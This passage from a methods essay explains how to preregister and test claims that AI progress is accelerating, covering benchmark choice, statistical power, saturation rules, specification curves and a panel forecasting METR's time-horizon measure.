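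The November version no longer makes even this claim. All its intervals for trends in the task price include zero. One weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. A rule for choosing the window can stop an author from picking the more exciting result, but it can't make up for having so little data.

Zhu also moved the end of the main window from August to July after seeing the August data, overriding another rule fixed beforehand. This reduced the yearly fall in the token price from 52% to 40% (from 0.73 to 0.51 in logarithms). If nothing else in the calculation changed, August alone accounted for about a third of the 19-month fall. There was good reason to drop August, because prices for the earlier months came from archived web pages, while August's came from live pages, which list many models that the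 archive never captured. For 141 of 496 models, August was the first month with any price. Still, a reader who saw only the new figure wouldn't know how much the result depended on one month.

### What preregistration adds

A preregistration is a dated public document in which researchers set out their question, data and analysis before they see the results. It lets readers tell a planned test from a pattern somebody noticed afterwards. Researchers may still explore the data or change the plan, as long as they say so.

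Zhu registered the study after collecting the prices but before estimating anything. The August version lists three later changes. One replaced the planned method of detecting saturated benchmarks, because the chosen statistical model assumes that a benchmark is equally informative at every level of ability and so can't reveal saturation. Zhu also predicted in the registration that capability estimates would be least certain for the newest and strongest models, but they were most certain for those models, because evaluators run them on more benchmarks.

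Registering after the data exist offers limited protection, since an analyst who knows the market may guess which choices will produce a large effect. Researchers studying AI progress can get better protection by registering before developers release the models to be measured. Developers rarely commit themselves in this way. Reed and colleagues found that even detailed safety reports didn't specify results that would overturn their conclusions.

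### The claim and the models

The plan should begin with a claim that could turn out to be false. The claim should name a measure, a date, a baseline and a size, as in "From January 2027, the record on Epoch's index will rise at least 30% faster than the earlier 15 points a year." "AI is accelerating" is too vague. The claim should also state the unit, as the difference between token and task prices shows. A safety claim should name the behaviour and the conditions, for example how often models complete forbidden actions in a given test with the developer's filters switched off.

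The plan should next define which models count. It should specify whether the series includes only record-setters or follows one product line, because in spring 2026 Anthropic's records pointed to a speed-up while its Opus line did not. It should also specify whether unreleased models count, whether a model is dated by its release or the end of its training, and what happens if evaluators can't get access to a record-setter. Models with several reasoning settings also need a rule. In Zhu's index, a model sold at one price with four settings appears four times, so each appearance gets a quarter of the weight. A frontier series could instead use the highest setting under a fixed spending limit.

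### Choosing the series

A series is useful only if its scores reflect the property the claim is about, the best models have room to improve, and it includes enough older models to establish the earlier rate of progress. The harness, budget and grader must also stay the same, and preferably someone other than the developers should run the tests.

Requiring a long history of scores conflicts with avoiding contamination, because any rule that rewards a long history will favour benchmarks whose answers have been public for years. To connect older and newer models on one scale, Zhu needed anchors, benchmarks that both groups had taken. A benchmark qualified if it had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and if the scores after that date had a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. This rule selects for a long history and headroom. Ten of the 64 benchmarks qualified, but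 seven of those were older than nearly all the models. One way to test for contamination is to compare models from before and after a benchmark's publication, and for those seven there were almost no earlier models to compare.

Zhu could still compare models by year of release. Six of the nine anchors with enough data behaved differently for newer models than ability alone would predict, and contamination is one possible cause. Removing all six hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998). But under a standard correction for measurement error, removing them lowered the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.40 on a log scale, at least half of the original estimate. Under the planned method, the reduction was only 0.17, with an interval that included zero.

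Two indices can rank models identically but show different rates of progress, because a ranking doesn't record the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 115 and 130 on one index and 100, 115 and 120 on another. The ranking is the same on both, but only the second shows progress slowing to a third of its earlier pace. Anyone choosing a series should therefore check how the slope changes when a suspect benchmark is removed.

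The headroom a benchmark needs depends on the length of the window. If the best model scores 60% on a benchmark and the record rises by 24 points a year, it will reach 90% in 15 months, so the benchmark is a poor choice for a study that needs 18 months. METR's current task suite has a 16-hour ceiling, which makes it unsuitable for measuring the next acceleration, though it remains useful for describing the last one.

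Developers supplied 26% of all the scores in Zhu's data but 40% of those on the ten anchors, on which the scale depends most. A plan can require independent scores for its main series and use developers' scores only as a check. Since no series is likely to meet every requirement, it makes sense to register two with different weaknesses, such as a long public one and a newer private one, and to name the one that will decide the claim.

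### How long the window must be

The window should be long enough to reveal the smallest change that matters for the claim. With the usual 5% significance threshold, an analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change needs

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error of the slope

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. For the invented index, with its new record every two months, that standard error is 5.4 points a year after six months and 2.3 after twelve. The table assumes that the earlier rate is known to be 15 points a year.

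| True rise in the rate | Distance from the old rate after 6 months (standard errors) | Chance of detecting it | Distance after 12 months (standard errors) | Chance of detecting it | Shortest window with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 13% | 2.0 | 51% | 16 months |
| 50% | 1.4 | 29% | 3.3 | 91% | 12 months |
| 100% | 2.8 | 80% | 6.6 | over 99% | 6 months |

Half a year is just long enough to detect a doubling but much too short to detect a 30% rise. METR's staff said they would not be surprised if Anthropic had sped up by as little as 1.3 times, so a 30% rise is realistic to plan for. Even after a year, an analyst would miss a change that small about half the time.

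In practice, the earlier rate is an estimate. If it comes from 24 months of equally noisy records, detecting a 30% rise takes 18 months instead of 16. The estimate of the scatter must also come from earlier data, and correlated errors lengthen the required window further. If no feasible window is long enough, the options are to claim less or find a more precise measure.

A long window also delays the answer. Waiting 18 months may be unacceptable if the result is supposed to trigger a safety measure, and a company may prefer to act on weaker evidence. That choice depends on how harmful false alarms would be, and it is easier to defend if the company makes it before seeing the scores.

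### The test and the days on which to run it

The plan should then name the test, its threshold and the dates for applying it. Suppose the analyst tests the invented index after six months and again after twelve, each time at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9%. Testing after every new record would raise that chance further. A simple correction is to use 2.5% for each test, which lowers the chance of detecting a doubling at six months from 80% to 71%. If the analyst searches for an unknown date of change, the stricter thresholds that Andrews calculated apply instead.

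The plan also needs to define in advance how to interpret a result that isn't significant. After twelve months, an estimate of 15 points a year has a 95% interval that reaches 19.4, just below the 19.5 that a 30% rise would produce. An estimate of 16 would not exclude such a rise. The plan could therefore allow three verdicts: the rate has risen, any rise is smaller than 30%, or the data are inconclusive. Without the third option, people tend to report an inconclusive result as steady progress.

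### Rules for replacing a benchmark

A replacement rule needs an unambiguous trigger. Zhu counted a benchmark as saturated once half of the top tenth of models scored within 5 percentage points of the maximum. By this definition, MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, saturated in May 2025. The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the threshold. Of the ten anchors, one saturates at 2 points, three at 5 and six at 10. The rule should also specify whether a retired benchmark can return, because HellaSwag, a test of common sense, saturated in 2023 but no longer met the definition when a new generation of models arrived.

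Evaluators have to start moving to a new benchmark well before the old one saturates. The plan could have them start running both when the best score on the old benchmark passes 70%, and stop using the old one at 90%. If the best score rises 24 points a year, the two benchmarks overlap for ten months, which is enough time for about five record scores.

A plan fixed in advance should specify which edition of a benchmark supplies the headline figure. When METR (2026) replaced its task suite, it published doubling times on both the old and new tasks. Readers could see the effect of the change, but someone wanting to show fast or slow progress could quote whichever number suited them.

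### Reporting every reasonable alternative

Some choices will be arbitrary however careful the plan is. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed the specification curve in 2020 to show how much such choices matter. Researchers list every combination of choices that is a sensible and valid way to answer the question, remove duplicates, and run the rest. They plot the estimates from smallest to largest and mark under each one the choices that produced it. With three ways of selecting models, two starting dates, two harnesses and two ways of treating cheating, there would be 24 estimates. If the twelve highest all came from one harness, a reader could see that the disagreement came from the choice of harness.

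The estimates aren't independent evidence, because they all use much the same data, so the method includes a joint test. For a trend, an analyst could take the deviations from a steady line, shuffle them among the dates many times, and run all 24 analyses on each artificial series. The analyst would then count how often a series with no acceleration produces a median estimate as high as the real one, or as many significant results.

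Zhu's November version shows all 15 registered specifications side by side. Separately, it combines three treatments of measurement error with two sets of anchors. The six resulting estimates of the yearly fall in token price range from 0.34 to 0.89, and four of their intervals exclude zero. This is much stronger evidence that the price fell than for any particular rate. The 128 combinations of curve, measure and data preparation in Epoch AI's April study likewise supported an acceleration but no exact rate. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's speed-up would be far more informative if METR marked the choices behind each estimate.

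An author can still manipulate a specification curve by deciding which specifications count as reasonable, either including many minor variations of a favoured analysis to make it look robust or including a few absurd ones to make a result look fragile. Registering the list of specifications in advance, or letting a critic add to it, makes this harder.

### A panel that forecast METR's measure

Forecasters also have to fix a measure before they know the result. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May, of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours,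 and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This passed the public's median forecast and came within 10% of the experts' median, with almost eight months left before the deadline. The question had specified the measure, the success rate and the deadline, so respondents could not later reinterpret their forecasts. The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few respondents may have seen the result before answering.

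The early result is evidence against the rate the panel assumed, but it provides little evidence about whether progress had sped up since the winter. The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of the year implies a doubling time of about 216 days, slightly slower than METR's long-run trend. With the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI had fitted to METR's recent 80% horizons, the forecast would have been about 6 hours. Mythos Preview also dates from about when the survey opened, so the jump reflects METR's publication schedule as well as the pace of development.

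On a second question about the same measure, the median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings. The experts expected about that many in the last eight months of 2026, but here the same growth takes three or four years. Together the two medians imply a sharp slowdown, though they need not match any one expert's forecast. If the panel had been asked only about 2030, nobody could have tested its expectations before the end of the decade.

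Repeated surveys also have a selection problem, because different people may answer each time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question about AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and compared only the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. This is similar to rerunning the same models on a new edition of a benchmark. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of technological importance.

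The wording of a question matters as much as its date. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics found an error in how it had framed one question, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The question asked people to predict a later judgement by others. Forecasts of a published number avoid that problem, but they depend on the organisation that publishes it. A question about METR's horizon therefore needs a rule for how to settle it if METR changes its tasks or stops reporting the number.

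### Can a fixed series be trusted for long?

The main objection to fixing a series is that developers can train for it. If the plan is registered publicly, companies also know when the window closes, and one could rush out a strong model just before that date, when a single release has the most influence on the slope. The series may also saturate, in which case the plan would commit everyone to a benchmark that can no longer measure progress.

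Replacement rules deal with saturation fairly well, provided that the successor exists in time. Training for the test is harder to deal with, and the usual remedy is to hold some tasks back. Evaluators randomly split a pool of tasks, publish one part and keep the other private. A model that has merely learned the published tasks should score worse on the private ones. To prove later that they didn't alter the private tasks, evaluators can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file. Zhu records hashes of the inputs to each analysis for a similar purpose.

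Comparing scores on public and private tasks requires more tasks than most benchmarks have. With 200 tasks in each part and scores near 70%, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 4.6 points, so an 80% chance of detection requires a gap of about 13 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,300 tasks in each part. A company whose model takes the test through its own interface can also see the private questions unless an agreement prevents it, so evaluators would have to use a fresh portion for each round. If a company trains on thousands of similar tasks, scores on both parts will rise together, so the comparison can detect memorisation but not narrow specialisation. The plan needs a second series of a different kind to detect specialisation.

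No set of rules will cover everything, as Zhu's August prices showed, so the plan should say how to amend it. An amendment is most convincing if the analyst makes it before seeing the scores it affects. If the problem is found only afterwards, the analyst should publish the results under both the old rule and the new one. Choosing afresh each time would avoid tying the analyst to a bad benchmark, but readers couldn't tell whether the analyst dropped a series because it had stopped working or because its results were unwelcome.
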